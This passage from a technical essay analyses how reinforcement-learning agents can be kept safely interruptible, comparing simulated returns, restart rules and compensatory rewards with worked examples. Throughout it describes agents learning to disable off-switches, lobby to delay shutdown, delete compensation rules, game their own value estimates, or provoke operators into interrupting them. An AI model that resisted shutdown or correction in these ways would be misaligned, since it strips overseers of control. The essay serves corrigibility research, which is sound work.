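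This was a safe assumption for a robot in a grid that could only move and use the switch. It is less safe for an agent that writes and runs programs, because its ordinary actions might include editing the files that control it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes protection from tampering in its definition of interruptibility. It advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges.

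Following that advice would prevent the agent from changing the redirection, but the assumption also requires that the agent cannot observe it. The agent might still be able to read a log entry that records the switch from camera to simulation. It would then know when it was in the simulation, however good the simulated images were. This does no harm as long as the agent learns only from reward and the simulation gives the correct rewards. For other kinds of agent, designers would have to restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can change.

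### Agents that can predict an interruption

The agent in the experiment was model-free, meaning it learned the values of actions without learning to predict their results. It could discover that disabling the switch was worthwhile only by doing it and seeing its reward rise. An agent with a model of its environment can work this out beforehand from what it knows about switches and where it ends up after an interruption.

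Designers who need a sufficiently general agent cannot avoid a learned model by choosing a model-free agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one. They defined a model as an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and showed how to recover these estimates from the agent's choices alone.

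In their method, an observer asks the agent to choose between two goals that it cannot both achieve. For the workbench robot, one goal might be to choose to stay at the bench 100 times and end up in the storeroom after no more than five of those choices. The other would be to end up there after more than five. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the observer can work out how often staying at the bench leads to the storeroom by repeating the question with different numbers in place of five. An agent that chooses well must have this information somewhere in its policy.

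The accuracy of the recovered model depends on how capable the agent is. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one, so with δ = 0.1 it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best rate. If n = 101, δ = 0.1 and a restoration follows one step of work in 20, the error is at most 0.03. The true probability is 0.05, so the agent must have learned that restorations happen. If restorations follow only one step in 1,000, the bound is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so even a fairly capable agent need not have learned anything about them.

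*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose some actions at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. This brings the theorem closer to real robots, which usually do both. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

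Neither result applies to the agent in Riedl and Harrison's grid, because that agent had a single goal. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. Both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true if it can permanently disable its switch. But the designers of a general-purpose robot could not rely on it being model-free, as the robot in the grid was.

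The two-phase return would still help with such a robot. If the simulation is accurate and the robot resumes in the right state, its data contain no restorations, and a model learned from those data will predict none. But a general agent also learns from other sources. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, such an agent should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each new environment. An agent that has seen a person stop another machine with a red button could apply that knowledge to its own button, even if it had never lost reward to an interruption.

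### The missing proof

In their experiments with the full method, Riedl and Harrison checked only that the agent could not earn more reward than it was already earning. They did not prove that a Q-learning agent using their method can never learn to disable the switch. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, but their proof applies to their own definition of an interruption, which involves no simulation.

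A limited argument supports the simulation method. Q-learning converges to the correct values for the transitions and rewards in its data if it tries every action in every state often enough and reduces its learning rate suitably. If every simulated step has the same probabilities and rewards as a real one, and entering and leaving the simulation looks like an ordinary step, then the agent's data follow the same rules as those of an uninterrupted agent, and its Q-values converge to the same numbers. Disabling the switch does not increase those values, so the agent has no reason to do it.

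The argument holds only if its conditions are met, and most of the limits described above are cases where one of them fails. The condition about leaving the simulation is the hardest to guarantee by design. In the grid, a single cell gave 10 points. The virtual copy stayed in that cell and the physical copy walked back to it, so the two were in the same state when the transfer took place. If a task has several high-reward states or keeps the robot moving, the physical copy can reach a state of maximum observed reward while the virtual copy is in a different state, and the agent's data then contain a jump.

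## Which state to restart in when the task runs in a cycle

In many tasks, the robot has no single work cell to return to. A delivery robot, for example, loads, drives, unloads and drives back, and it earns its reward at one point on each round. When the physical copy makes a delivery, the virtual copy could be anywhere on the round.

Riedl and Harrison give two reasons for ending phase 1 at a state of maximum observed reward. First, a complex task may involve a cycle of states, and an agent that reaches the cycle's highest-reward state has re-entered the cycle. Second, if the agent resumed in a state with a lower reward, the learning update would pass that lower reward back to the last state the virtual copy was in. Any drop in the Q-value of a state that belongs to the task could, in theory, lead the agent to prefer disabling the switch.

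They also tested the rule in a second layout, which gives better evidence for it than the first. They moved the switch by one cell and removed the penalty for steps outside the task cell. With immediate return, the agent now disabled the switch every time and earned 9,970 points per trial, so it was away from the task cell for only three of the 1,000 steps. With the two-phase return, it did not learn to disable the switch. But this layout also has only one rewarding cell, so neither experiment tests the rule on a cycle.

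### A delivery round with one reward

The following example and its calculations do not come from their paper. A robot goes round four states, A → B → C → D → A, and earns 10 points each time it enters D, where it makes its delivery. The other steps earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value of C is:

V(C) = 10 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 29.08

Each additional step before the next delivery multiplies a state's value by 0.9, so B is worth 26.17, A 23.55 and D 21.20. D has the highest reward but the lowest value, because a robot there has just collected its reward and must complete the whole round before the next one.

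Suppose the physical copy enters D and the method reconnects the learning agent there. According to the agent's data, the virtual copy's last action led to D. The target for that action is r + 0.9 × 21.20, which depends on whether r includes the 10 points for entering D.

| Virtual copy's last state | Old Q-value | Change in target if the 10 points count | Change if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
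| D | 21.20 | +7.88 | −2.12 |
| A | 23.55 | +5.53 | −4.47 |
| B | 26.17 | +2.91 | −7.09 |
| C | 29.08 | 0 | −10.00 |

If the points count, the target is 29.08, the highest value on the round, so no Q-value falls. Riedl and Harrison seem to assume this, since they write that the virtual copy's last state receives an increase. They consider the increase harmless because the agent would have to walk to the switch to get it again.

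However, their description also allows a different program. The method deletes the physical copy, which earned the 10 points, so a programmer could reasonably combine the reward from the virtual copy's last simulated step with the robot's real position. A virtual copy in C would then lose nothing, because its simulated delivery also earned 10 points, but a copy in B would still lose 7.09. The rule protects the agent's values only if the program credits the physical copy's reward to the virtual copy's last action.

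Even that is not enough for every cycle. Riedl and Harrison write that if several states give the maximum reward, entering any of them ends the simulation. Suppose the robot also earns 10 points for entering C. The value of B is then 55.25, because the robot is about to collect two rewards in a row. C and D both satisfy the rule, but if the agent resumes in D, it gets credit for the second reward and not the first. The target is then only 50.28, which is 4.97 less than the value of B.

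### When the trigger comes late or never

The rule also works only if the robot can earn the maximum reward again. Suppose the delivery robot once received 50 points for finding a lost parcel. After the next interruption, the physical copy returns to its round and earns 10 points per delivery, but no single reward reaches 50, so Phase 1 never ends. The robot keeps working with a frozen policy while the learning agent stays in the simulation. The operators might not notice, because the deliveries still arrive. Designers could avoid this by letting old records expire, for instance by counting only rewards from the last 1,000 steps.

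Random variation in the reward causes a similar problem. Suppose each delivery earns 10 points plus or minus a small random amount, so no reward occurs twice. To end phase 1, the physical copy then has to beat the agent's highest reward so far. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the probability of such a record for independent draws from one distribution. Each of n draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the last one is a record with probability 1/n. After 999 deliveries, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record. The expected number of records grows logarithmically, from about 7.5 in the first 1,000 deliveries to about 14.4 in the first million.

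*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) and *Records in a changing world* both note that the average wait for the next record is infinite. A record from n deliveries stands for another m with probability n/(n + m), and this probability falls too slowly as m grows for the average wait to be finite. After 1,000 deliveries, the physical copy has an even chance of needing more than 1,000 more, and a 1 in 10 chance of needing more than 9,000 more. The size of the variation makes no difference, so even variation of a thousandth of a point is enough to cause the delay.

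If the rewards take only a few fixed values, the highest one recurs. A robot that earns 15 points instead of 10 on one delivery in 50 would stay in phase 1 for 50 deliveries on average, or 200 steps. Comparing the average reward for entering each state, instead of single rewards, would remove most of the delay. D itself would then be the trigger, and an unusually good delivery would not raise the threshold.

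A high reward can also lie off the cycle. Suppose a side room four moves from A pays 12 points per visit, and the return to A takes another four moves. One visit followed by normal deliveries is worth 18.89 at A, compared with 23.55 for going straight on, so a trained robot doesn't go there. It may still have earned the 12 points once while exploring. Q-learning maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, which may not include the highest single reward. The physical copy therefore stays on its round and never triggers phase 2, although Riedl and Harrison expect the agent's current policy to lead it back to any state of maximum observed reward.

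If the operator had instead parked the robot beyond the side room, the robot could pass through the room on its way back, collect the 12 points and trigger phase 2 while still four moves away from its round. The first reason for the rule would then not apply, because the agent would not be back in the cycle. With the 12 points credited, the target would be 25.91, and a virtual copy in C would lose 3.17.

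### Matching the virtual copy

The most direct alternative is to reconnect the agent when both copies are in the same state. The last simulated step then leads to the same state it would have led to anyway, so the update doesn't pass back an unusual value.

On a regular round, though, the copies may never meet. If the physical copy joins the round two states behind the virtual copy, it stays two states behind, because both move one state per step. If it joins at a random point, its chance of being in step with the virtual copy is 1 in 4 on a round of four states and 1 in 100 on a round of 100.

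Random delays can bring the copies to the same state. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of staying where it is at each step, two copies on the four-state cycle meet after 17 to 22 steps on average, depending on how far apart they started. On a 100-state cycle, two copies that start half a cycle apart take about 13,900 steps on average.

Making one copy wait is more reliable. If the physical copy waits, the robot stands idle for up to three steps on the four-state round. Pausing the simulation and the agent's count of time steps is better, because the robot keeps working as it continues to the state the virtual copy is about to enter, and the agent's data contain no sign of the pause.

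Once designers can pause the learning agent, they may not need a simulation to protect its values. They could pause it when the operator presses the switch, let a frozen copy bring the robot back to the state in which it stopped, and let the agent continue from there. The agent would miss only the practice it gets in the simulation. With either method, the robot may never return to exactly the same state if that state includes the contents of a shelf or the position of a forklift.

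Reconnecting in a state of equal value is a less strict rule than matching the state. A program could compute the update's target in advance and reconnect when the target is close to the old estimate. On the delivery round, both rules usually select the same state because all four values differ. In a warehouse with two identical loading bays, the robot could resume at either one.

This rule relies on estimates that may be wrong. Early in training, many states have nearly the same Q-value because the agent has not learned to distinguish them. The robot might resume in a distant storeroom whose estimated value happens to match. One-step Q-learning would pass back no loss at that moment, but a method that sums rewards over many steps would pass back the loss from the long walk.

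### Relative values in tasks without an end

A discounted value combines the robot's long-run rate of reward with the effect of its current position in the cycle. Restoring the robot once changes only its position, so average-reward learning, which separates the two, is a natural way to compare restart states in an endless task.

It does not discount later rewards, and it ranks policies by their average reward per step. The delivery robot earns 10 points every four steps, so its average reward, r̄, is 2.5. Each state then gets a value based on how far future rewards are above or below this average. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses this approach, calls the sum of these differences the differential return:

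G = (r₀ − r̄) + (r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + …

The expected differential return from a state is its differential value, or relative value. Only the differences between relative values affect which action is best, so one state can have the value 0. If that state is D, the other values follow by working backwards round the cycle:

C: 10 − 2.5 + 0 = 7.5

B: 0 − 2.5 + 7.5 = 5

A: 0 − 2.5 + 5 = 2.5

On a perfectly regular round, the sum for G keeps rising and falling without settling, so the values come from these relations between neighbouring states. Each step nearer to the delivery raises the value by 2.5 points, the robot's average reward per step.

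These values help explain the earlier table. If the agent resumes in D with credit for the delivery, a virtual copy in D, A, B or C gains 7.5, 5, 2.5 or 0 points, respectively. A copy in B would have needed two steps to make its delivery, but in its data it needed only one, and the saved step is worth 2.5 points. Without the credit, each result is 10 points lower, because in the data the robot has passed the delivery point and received nothing. The discounted figures differ slightly because discounting also gives less weight to later rounds.

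*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how large r̄/(1 − γ), the part of the discounted value that all states share, can become. In its example, a three-state cycle that earns 3 points per round, the values lie between 3.93 and 6.15 at γ = 0.8 and between 98.99 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99. The relative values are 1, 0 and −1 at both discount factors. For the delivery robot, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the shared part from 25 to 250, while the difference between the best and worst states only changes from 7.88 to 7.54.

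This matters for an agent that uses a neural network instead of a table. At γ = 0.99, the difference between a good and a poor restart state on the round is about 3 per cent of the total value, so an approximation error of that size can hide it. Naik and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes most of the value that all states share. An error of k in the estimate shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). If idle steps during interruptions lowered the delivery robot's estimate from 2.5 to 2.25, every value at γ = 0.9 would rise by 2.5. The ranking of actions would stay the same, so the estimate need not be exact.

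It is also possible to learn relative values without any discounting. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced an algorithm called Differential Q-learning, which uses the following difference between target and estimate:

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

After each step, the algorithm uses δ to adjust both the Q-value and its estimate of r̄. The estimate provably converges to the best possible average reward under several conditions, one of which is that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best long-run average then doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and a single bad restart causes only a temporary loss. This condition fails if the agent can permanently disable its switch, or if a robot restarts somewhere it cannot leave.

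Average-reward learning helps designers evaluate a restart state, but it does not reduce the incentive to disable the switch. Suppose a restoration occurs once in 100 steps, the virtual copy is equally likely to be in any of the four states, and the agent resumes in D without credit for the delivery. The agent loses an average of 6.25 points per restoration, or about 0.06 points per step. A three-step detour to disable the switch forgoes 7.5 points, which the agent recovers after about 120 steps. Without discounting, the detour is worthwhile no matter how rare restorations are, so the restart rule has to be more accurate.

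### Restarting at the start of the task

Operators may find it simplest to return the robot to the same starting state after every interruption, because they know where the robot is and don't have to track the virtual copy. If the delivery robot restarts in A and receives no reward for the transfer, a virtual copy in D loses nothing, because A was its next state. A copy in B loses 4.97 and one in C loses 7.88. If the starting state is a charging dock five moves before A, the loss is between 8.68 and 16.56.

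Other research on restart states has mostly aimed to speed up exploration. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) started some of a simulated agent's episodes in states it had visited before. They chose those states at random, by the size of the error in the agent's estimates, or from the episodes with the most reward. They warned that the last method can fill the agent's memory with episodes that reach one easy goal. Those episodes earn high returns, so the agent restarts from them more often and collects more like them. They limited this by grouping each restarted episode with the one it came from.

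*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks in reinforcement learning, uses a rule that makes the probability of restarting in a state inversely proportional to the number of visits to it. If the delivery robot had been in each state of its round 1,000 times and in a storeroom once, this rule would put it in the storeroom more than 99 per cent of the time. The rule may help exploration, but it is a poor choice after an interruption. These methods also start a new episode, so a bad starting state does not lower the value of the agent's earlier work.

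If the agent uses a neural network, the choice of restart state can also affect which states the network is most accurate in. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that a network becomes more accurate in the states the agent visits often, sometimes at the expense of others. A robot that always resumes in D may therefore learn the part of its round after D better than the rest.

The closest experimental work is *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025), which studied simulated robots that move to an initial state when a reset occurs. The task never ends, and rewards after a reset still count. This resembles an interruption in which the operator returns the robot to its start, except that no person takes control.

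One set of experiments compared five tasks without resets with versions that reset at random, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. With SAC, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, resets made a simulated swimmer's advantage over random behaviour about 15 times as large, and that of a humanoid that had to stand up about three times as large. Two tasks that involved reaching for or pushing an object showed little change. The comparison somewhat favours resets, because it uses the best of three reset rates.

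Wan and colleagues found two reasons why resets helped. The humanoid had got stuck near the ground, and resets moved it out of positions it had failed to leave by itself. The angle of the swimmer's front segment kept drifting into values the swimmer had never seen, and resets kept it near its starting position. When the researchers described the same angles within a single full turn, three of the four algorithms improved greatly without any resets. So a restart can be worth more to an agent than its present state, especially early in training.

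In a second set of experiments, the robot was reset and lost 10 points whenever it fell or flipped over. Wan and colleagues compared agents that counted rewards after the reset with agents that counted only the rewards before it. Over 10,000 steps, the humanoid trained with SAC reset about 164 times when later rewards counted, and between one and two times when they didn't. It also earned more per step when later rewards counted, 8.01 points compared with 6.16. Their explanation is that faster, riskier movement earned more than the resets took away. Because that humanoid restarted in a good state, standing upright, it learned to move in ways that made it fall more often.

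A larger penalty for each reset usually made resets rarer. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 point to 100, the same humanoid went from about 215 resets to about two, and its reward before subtracting the penalty hardly changed. But a four-legged robot trained with SAC reset about as often as before and earned less, 6.67 points per step instead of 7.61. A designer would therefore have to test both the reset penalty and the restart state for each task.

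They also let agents decide when to reset, as a cleaning robot might ask someone to free it from cables and put it back on its dock. Many agents did about as well as those with fixed reset conditions, but the humanoid did considerably worse with every algorithm. A robot that must judge when to restart has more to learn than one that restarts automatically after a fall.

Wan and colleagues also describe work on autonomous reinforcement learning, in which an agent alternates between its main task and a second task, such as moving back to the initial state. In phase 1 of the two-phase return, a policy trained to reach a chosen restart state could steer the robot there, even if the task policy would never do so. Designers could then choose the restart state for its value instead of waiting for the robot to earn its highest reward.

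## Paying the agent for what the interruption costs it

A designer can also let the robot resume wherever the operator releases it and add a reward that makes up for the loss from the interruption. Researchers call this a compensatory or corrective reward. This method needs no simulation or second copy of the agent, but the designer has to get the amount right.

Armstrong gave a general formula for the amount in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a short online post:

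C = V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁)

Here R₀ and π₀ are the agent's reward function and policy before a change, and R₁ and π₁ are its reward function and policy afterwards. V is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect under each pair. The first term gives the agent what it would have expected without the change, and the second subtracts what it expects to earn after the change. Its expected total is then V(R₀|π₀) whether or not the change happens, so it gains nothing by resisting or causing the change.

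An example in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows why the second term is needed. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it plans for both jobs together, it gives everyone a wristband, which is worth 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 if it judges by appearance. A corrective reward between the two jobs takes away the points the robot expects from serving drinks. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves whoever has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent given this corrective reward acts optimally for the first reward function before the change and for the second one after it.

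### When the right payment is zero

During an interruption, somebody else chooses the agent's actions. This usually changes the policy but not the reward function, and in that case R₀ and R₁ are the same. An off-policy learner's values do not depend on the policy it follows, so the two terms are equal and the compensatory reward is zero. Armstrong used this to explain why off-policy learners are already safely interruptible.

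Sarsa does need compensation, because its target includes the value of the action actually taken next. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the correction to its Q-value as αγ[Q(s′,a) − Q(s′,a′)], where a is the action the agent would have chosen and a′ is the one that replaces it. Suppose the robot has just reached its workbench, where staying is worth 10, and a person makes it turn round, which is worth 8.1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the correction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.855. Sarsa then learns the same value it would have learned without the interruption.

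Both terms of this correction use the same next state, s′, so it does not compensate the agent for a jump to a distant storeroom. The zero compensation for Q-learning doesn't either. Compensating for a bad restart requires comparing two states as well as two policies.

### The neutral payment at resumption

For a Q-learning agent, the neutral payment is the target the agent would have had without the interruption minus the target it gets. In the work-cell example with γ = 0.9, where the robot resumes three moves from its work, this is:

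100 − 70.19 = 29.81

The program adds this amount to the reward for the step that contains the jump. That reward rises from −1 to 28.81, and the new target is 28.81 + 0.9 × 79.1 = 100. The value of staying at work does not change, no matter how often people interrupt the robot.

Riedl and Harrison considered artificial rewards of this kind and rejected them without an experiment. Their first objection was that the precise amount is hard to compute. In the work-cell example, the amount depends on where the operator releases the robot. It is 11 points for one move away, 29.81 for three and 71.65 for ten, and higher still if the agent's data include the time under remote control. To compute these amounts, a program needs the restart state, the agent's values and what the agent would have done next.

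They also objected that the extra reward has to reach the right states. Suppose the program gives it one step late, when the robot takes its first step back towards its work. The extra reward then has to be 33.12, because the update for the work cell discounts it once. The work cell keeps its value of 100, but the value of the restart cell rises from 79.1 towards 112.2 if the robot is rarely there except after an interruption. A robot two moves from its work would then estimate 100 for stepping away to the restart cell and only 89 for heading to work. The estimate for stepping away would not come down until the robot had visited the restart cell without getting the extra reward.

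### Paying too little or too much

Riedl and Harrison's remaining objection was that too little reward would not change the agent's decision, while too much could lead it to stop itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved both points in *Corrigibility* for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent will give up some payoff to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutting down is too low, and to make one more likely if it is too high. Their agent stops for good, but the same comparison of payoffs applies to an agent that resumes.

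Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that keeps operating after it is interrupted. It runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If the agent does not interfere, people press a button after six steps, and each petrol car made after that loses the agent 2 points. The agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a delay, and at 2 points it did not lobby. At 2.5 points it lobbied for an earlier press, which came after five steps, and at 3 points the press came after three steps. This agent had perfect knowledge of its world and did not learn, so the simulation tests the incentive but not whether a learning agent would discover it.

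Soares and colleagues note that a payment close to the exact one may be enough if manipulation would lose the agent a lot of reward. The table applies this to the work cell, with the switch in the next cell and a restart three moves away, and gives the smallest payment per restoration at which disabling the switch is no longer worthwhile. These figures, like the other calculations for the work cell, do not come from the papers.

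| Restorations per step of work | Smallest payment at γ = 0.9 | Smallest payment at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | none | 10.1 |
| One in 20 | none | 27.6 |
| One in 5 | 14.3 | 30.9 |
| One in 2 | 20.5 | 31.6 |
| Neutral payment, for comparison | 29.8 | 32.7 |

At γ = 0.9, half the neutral payment is enough even if people interrupt the robot on every fifth step. At γ = 0.99, the same robot needs about 95 per cent of it.

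There is less room for overpayment. Suppose the robot can press the switch itself, the switch is on the robot's route back to the work cell, and each press puts the robot three moves from that cell again. At the neutral payment, a robot standing at the switch does equally well by pressing it or by stepping into the work cell. If the payment is any higher, the robot does better to keep pressing the switch and walking back to it, without ever going to work. A robot already in the work cell loses points on the way to the switch, so it takes a larger overpayment to make leaving worthwhile. The overpayment needed is 3.3 points at γ = 0.9 and 0.33 points at γ = 0.99.

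A designer who is unsure of the amount should therefore aim slightly below the neutral payment. A fixed amount is risky even if it is right on average. For example, a payment of 29.81 is too small for a restart ten moves away and 18.81 too high for a restart one move away.

### Whether the walk to the switch prevents self-interruption

Overpayment can also happen without any artificial reward, if the agent resumes in a better state than it would have reached without the interruption. This can happen with Riedl and Harrison's two-phase return. They expected the walk to the button to offset the gain if actions are penalized and the button is far enough away.

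The following calculation, which is not from the paper, tests this claim on the four-state delivery round. Measured by average reward, a robot that resumes at the delivery point with credit for the delivery gains between 0 and 7.5 points. If the virtual copy is equally likely to be in any of the four states, the average gain is 3.75 points.

For each step of a detour, the robot loses its average reward per step, 2.5 points. If pressing the switch takes a one-step detour, the robot gains 3.75 points and loses 2.5, a net gain of 1.25. With a two-step detour it loses 5 points, for a net loss of 1.25. Riedl and Harrison's first condition is unnecessary here, since the steps themselves carry no penalty and the robot loses only time.

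The longer the round, the longer the detour needed to make pressing unprofitable. On a round of n states with one reward, the average gain from pressing equals what the robot loses in (n − 1)/2 steps, so a round of 100 states would need a detour of at least 50 steps. The detour must be even longer if the robot can predict when the operator will release it. On the four-state round, such a robot could time its press so that the virtual copy is in the worst position when the robot is released. It would then gain 7.5 points, and pressing would be profitable even with a two-step detour.

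Discounting makes pressing less attractive, because the loss from the detour comes before the interruption and the gain comes after it. If the interruption lasts 20 steps, the average gain at γ = 0.9 is worth about 0.5 points when the robot decides whether to press, far less than the loss from a one-step detour. At γ = 0.99 the gain is worth about 3.1 points, which is more than that loss.

Moving the switch further away would not stop the robot from getting people to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with too high a payoff for shutdown, and no way to press its own button, might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. A delivery robot could do this by driving too close to people, which would take no detour if they are on its normal route.

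The designer could instead cancel the gain with a negative payment, which Armstrong's formula allows because its second term can be larger than its first. On the delivery round, the program would subtract from the robot's reward whatever it gained from its restart state. Unlike the restart rule by itself, this works wherever the switch is, but it again requires the program to know the value of each state.

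### Errors in the value estimates

The compensating reward has to match the agent's own estimate of its loss, which early in training may be very different from the actual loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong.

Suppose the operator releases the robot three moves from its work, in a cell it has never visited, where all its Q-values are zero. The target for staying at work is then −1. A payment of 29.81, based on the true values, raises the target only to 28.81. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for staying falls from 100 to 92.9. The neutral payment for this agent is 101, which would keep the estimate at 100.

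A compensating reward based on the agent's own estimates avoids this drop, but it preserves errors in those estimates. Suppose the robot greatly overestimates the value of a corridor, and people stop it there almost every time. The reward makes up the difference between the inflated estimate and the value of what follows, so the estimate does not fall. The robot keeps going to the corridor because it seldom gets the uninterrupted experience that would correct the error.

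Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* describes a further problem with an agent that can alter how it makes its estimates. If the agent knows that a change is coming, it can increase its compensation by overestimating what it would have earned without the change and underestimating what it will earn afterwards. It can do this only to a limited extent, because it will have to use the same estimates for its later decisions. In *Example of double indifference*, an agent adopts a biased way of estimating only because of the compensatory reward.

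Armstrong's answer was to add a second reward, which the agent receives whenever it changes its estimator. This reward equals the compensation the agent would have expected without the change, minus the compensation it expects with the change. The agent's current estimator calculates both amounts, so the agent can't expect to gain from the change. Armstrong acknowledged that this offsets only the advantages the agent can foresee. A Q-learning agent in a grid cannot rewrite its update rule, so it does not need the second reward, but an agent that can edit its own code might.

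### Objections to indifference

Compensatory rewards are a form of utility indifference, a method Armstrong first proposed in the technical report *Utility indifference* (2010). The method adjusts an agent's goals so that two outcomes, such as a button being pressed or not pressed, have the same expected value. Most published criticism of the method concerns agents that plan ahead, and some of it applies to robots that resume their work.

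Like Orseau and Armstrong's agents, a compensated agent does not prepare for an interruption. Soares and colleagues proved that their compensated agent will accept any improvement to its normal work, however small, even if it makes a later shutdown go much worse. It does so because the compensation always rises to offset the damage. For example, when it writes software for heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. *Human Control* (2023) lists the same weakness and adds that such an agent may build other agents that cannot be shut down.

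In the work-cell example, neutral payments remove the robot's incentive to influence its restart state. Suppose the operator always releases the robot at its charging dock, and the robot could spend one step at work arranging for the dock to be one move away instead of ten. Without compensation, this would save it 60.65 points at each restoration. Neutral payments reduce that saving to zero, so the robot does not make the arrangement, and its owners lose the working time that a closer dock would have added.

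Holtman replied that part of the problem comes from how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. They placed its goals outside the world, where nothing could alter them. In his model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent has a reason to protect both its normal goals and those that apply after the button press. He proved that, in a large set of simulated worlds, his design meets all of their requirements, including that any new agents also obey the button.

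An agent will delete its compensation rule if it gains enough by doing so. In one simulation, Holtman offered the factory agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the rule. It refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards it lobbied to delay the button press. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that an agent using their corrective reward loses nothing by deleting it. They suggested reducing the amount that the formula subtracts by a small fraction, so that the agent would lose a little by deleting the corrective reward. This would deliberately overcompensate the agent, and the excess would have to be small enough that the agent doesn't start to seek interruptions.

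Another objection is that the agent may use interruptions to escape bad luck. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If its button is pressed, it instead receives the amount it would expect to earn given that the button is not pressed. The agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected amount rises from 5 points to 10.

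This depends on when the program calculates the payment. If it uses the agent's value at the moment of the press, the coin has already landed, so tails has reduced that value to zero and pressing gains nothing. Holtman's correction is calculated from the state of the world at that moment, and the neutral payment for the robot can be too. His factory agent lobbied at all five reported levels of lobbying power without this correction and at none of them with it.

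Exact indifference also gives no protection if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives the example of an agent that finds another use for the button's parts. He considered raising the payment to match whatever the agent could gain by avoiding shutdown, but an agent that is always exactly indifferent has no reason to choose one action over another. Holtman found the same sensitivity in his simulation, where the agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production in that step by 1 per cent, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1 per cent. He concluded that designers have to make sure tampering leaves the agent worse off, as it does in the work-cell example, where the robot loses about 21 points by disabling the switch.

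Some critics would replace indifference altogether. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that it is nearly impossible to balance an agent's incentives so that it is indifferent, and proposes agents that would prefer the button not be pressed but have a duty not to interfere with it. A reader's comment on Arbital's article objects that indifference treats the symptoms, when the aim should be an agent that takes into account that it can make mistakes.

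Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps the idea of compensation but changes what the agent is compensated for. His agent can refuse a change to its goals without penalty, and it predicts the value of each action on the assumption that it refuses. That prediction then replaces its reward for the action, whether it refuses or accepts, and it receives a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it has no incentive to protect its future reward.

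In the work-cell example, staying at work while refusing interruptions is worth 100, and going to disable the switch is worth 79.1. With a 1-point bonus for accepting interruptions, staying and accepting would be worth 101 and would be the agent's best option. The agent would have no reason to disable the switch, because it could already refuse without penalty. The size of the bonus hardly matters, whereas an error of 0.33 points in a compensatory reward could make the far-sighted robot seek interruptions.

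Hudson reports that agents learned such goals and behaved as intended in two grid experiments, one with shutdown and one with a major change of goals. He also says that his method does not strictly discourage an agent from blocking changes when it can do so without losing reward, so designers still have to ensure that disrupting the switch reduces the agent's reward.

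## Recording the interruption as the agent's own action

In Orseau and Armstrong's method, an interruption temporarily switches the agent to a different policy, and the agent's data record the actions it takes under that policy as its own. This requires no simulation or compensatory reward. They saw it as half of the solution. The other half is a learning rule whose estimates for good actions don't fall when the agent takes poor ones.

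Take the work-cell example with γ = 0.9, and suppose the operator drives the robot three moves away by sending it ordinary movement commands. The agent records three steps, with these targets:

leaving the work cell: −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89

moving from one cell away to two: −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1

moving from two cells away to three: −1 + 0.9 × 79.1 = 70.19

Each target is the correct value of its move, so a trained Q-table does not change. The entry for staying at work receives no update and remains at 100. In the earlier calculation, the data paired the agent's decision to stay with an arrival three moves away, so the target of 70.19 applied to the entry for staying.

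### The three parts of an interruption

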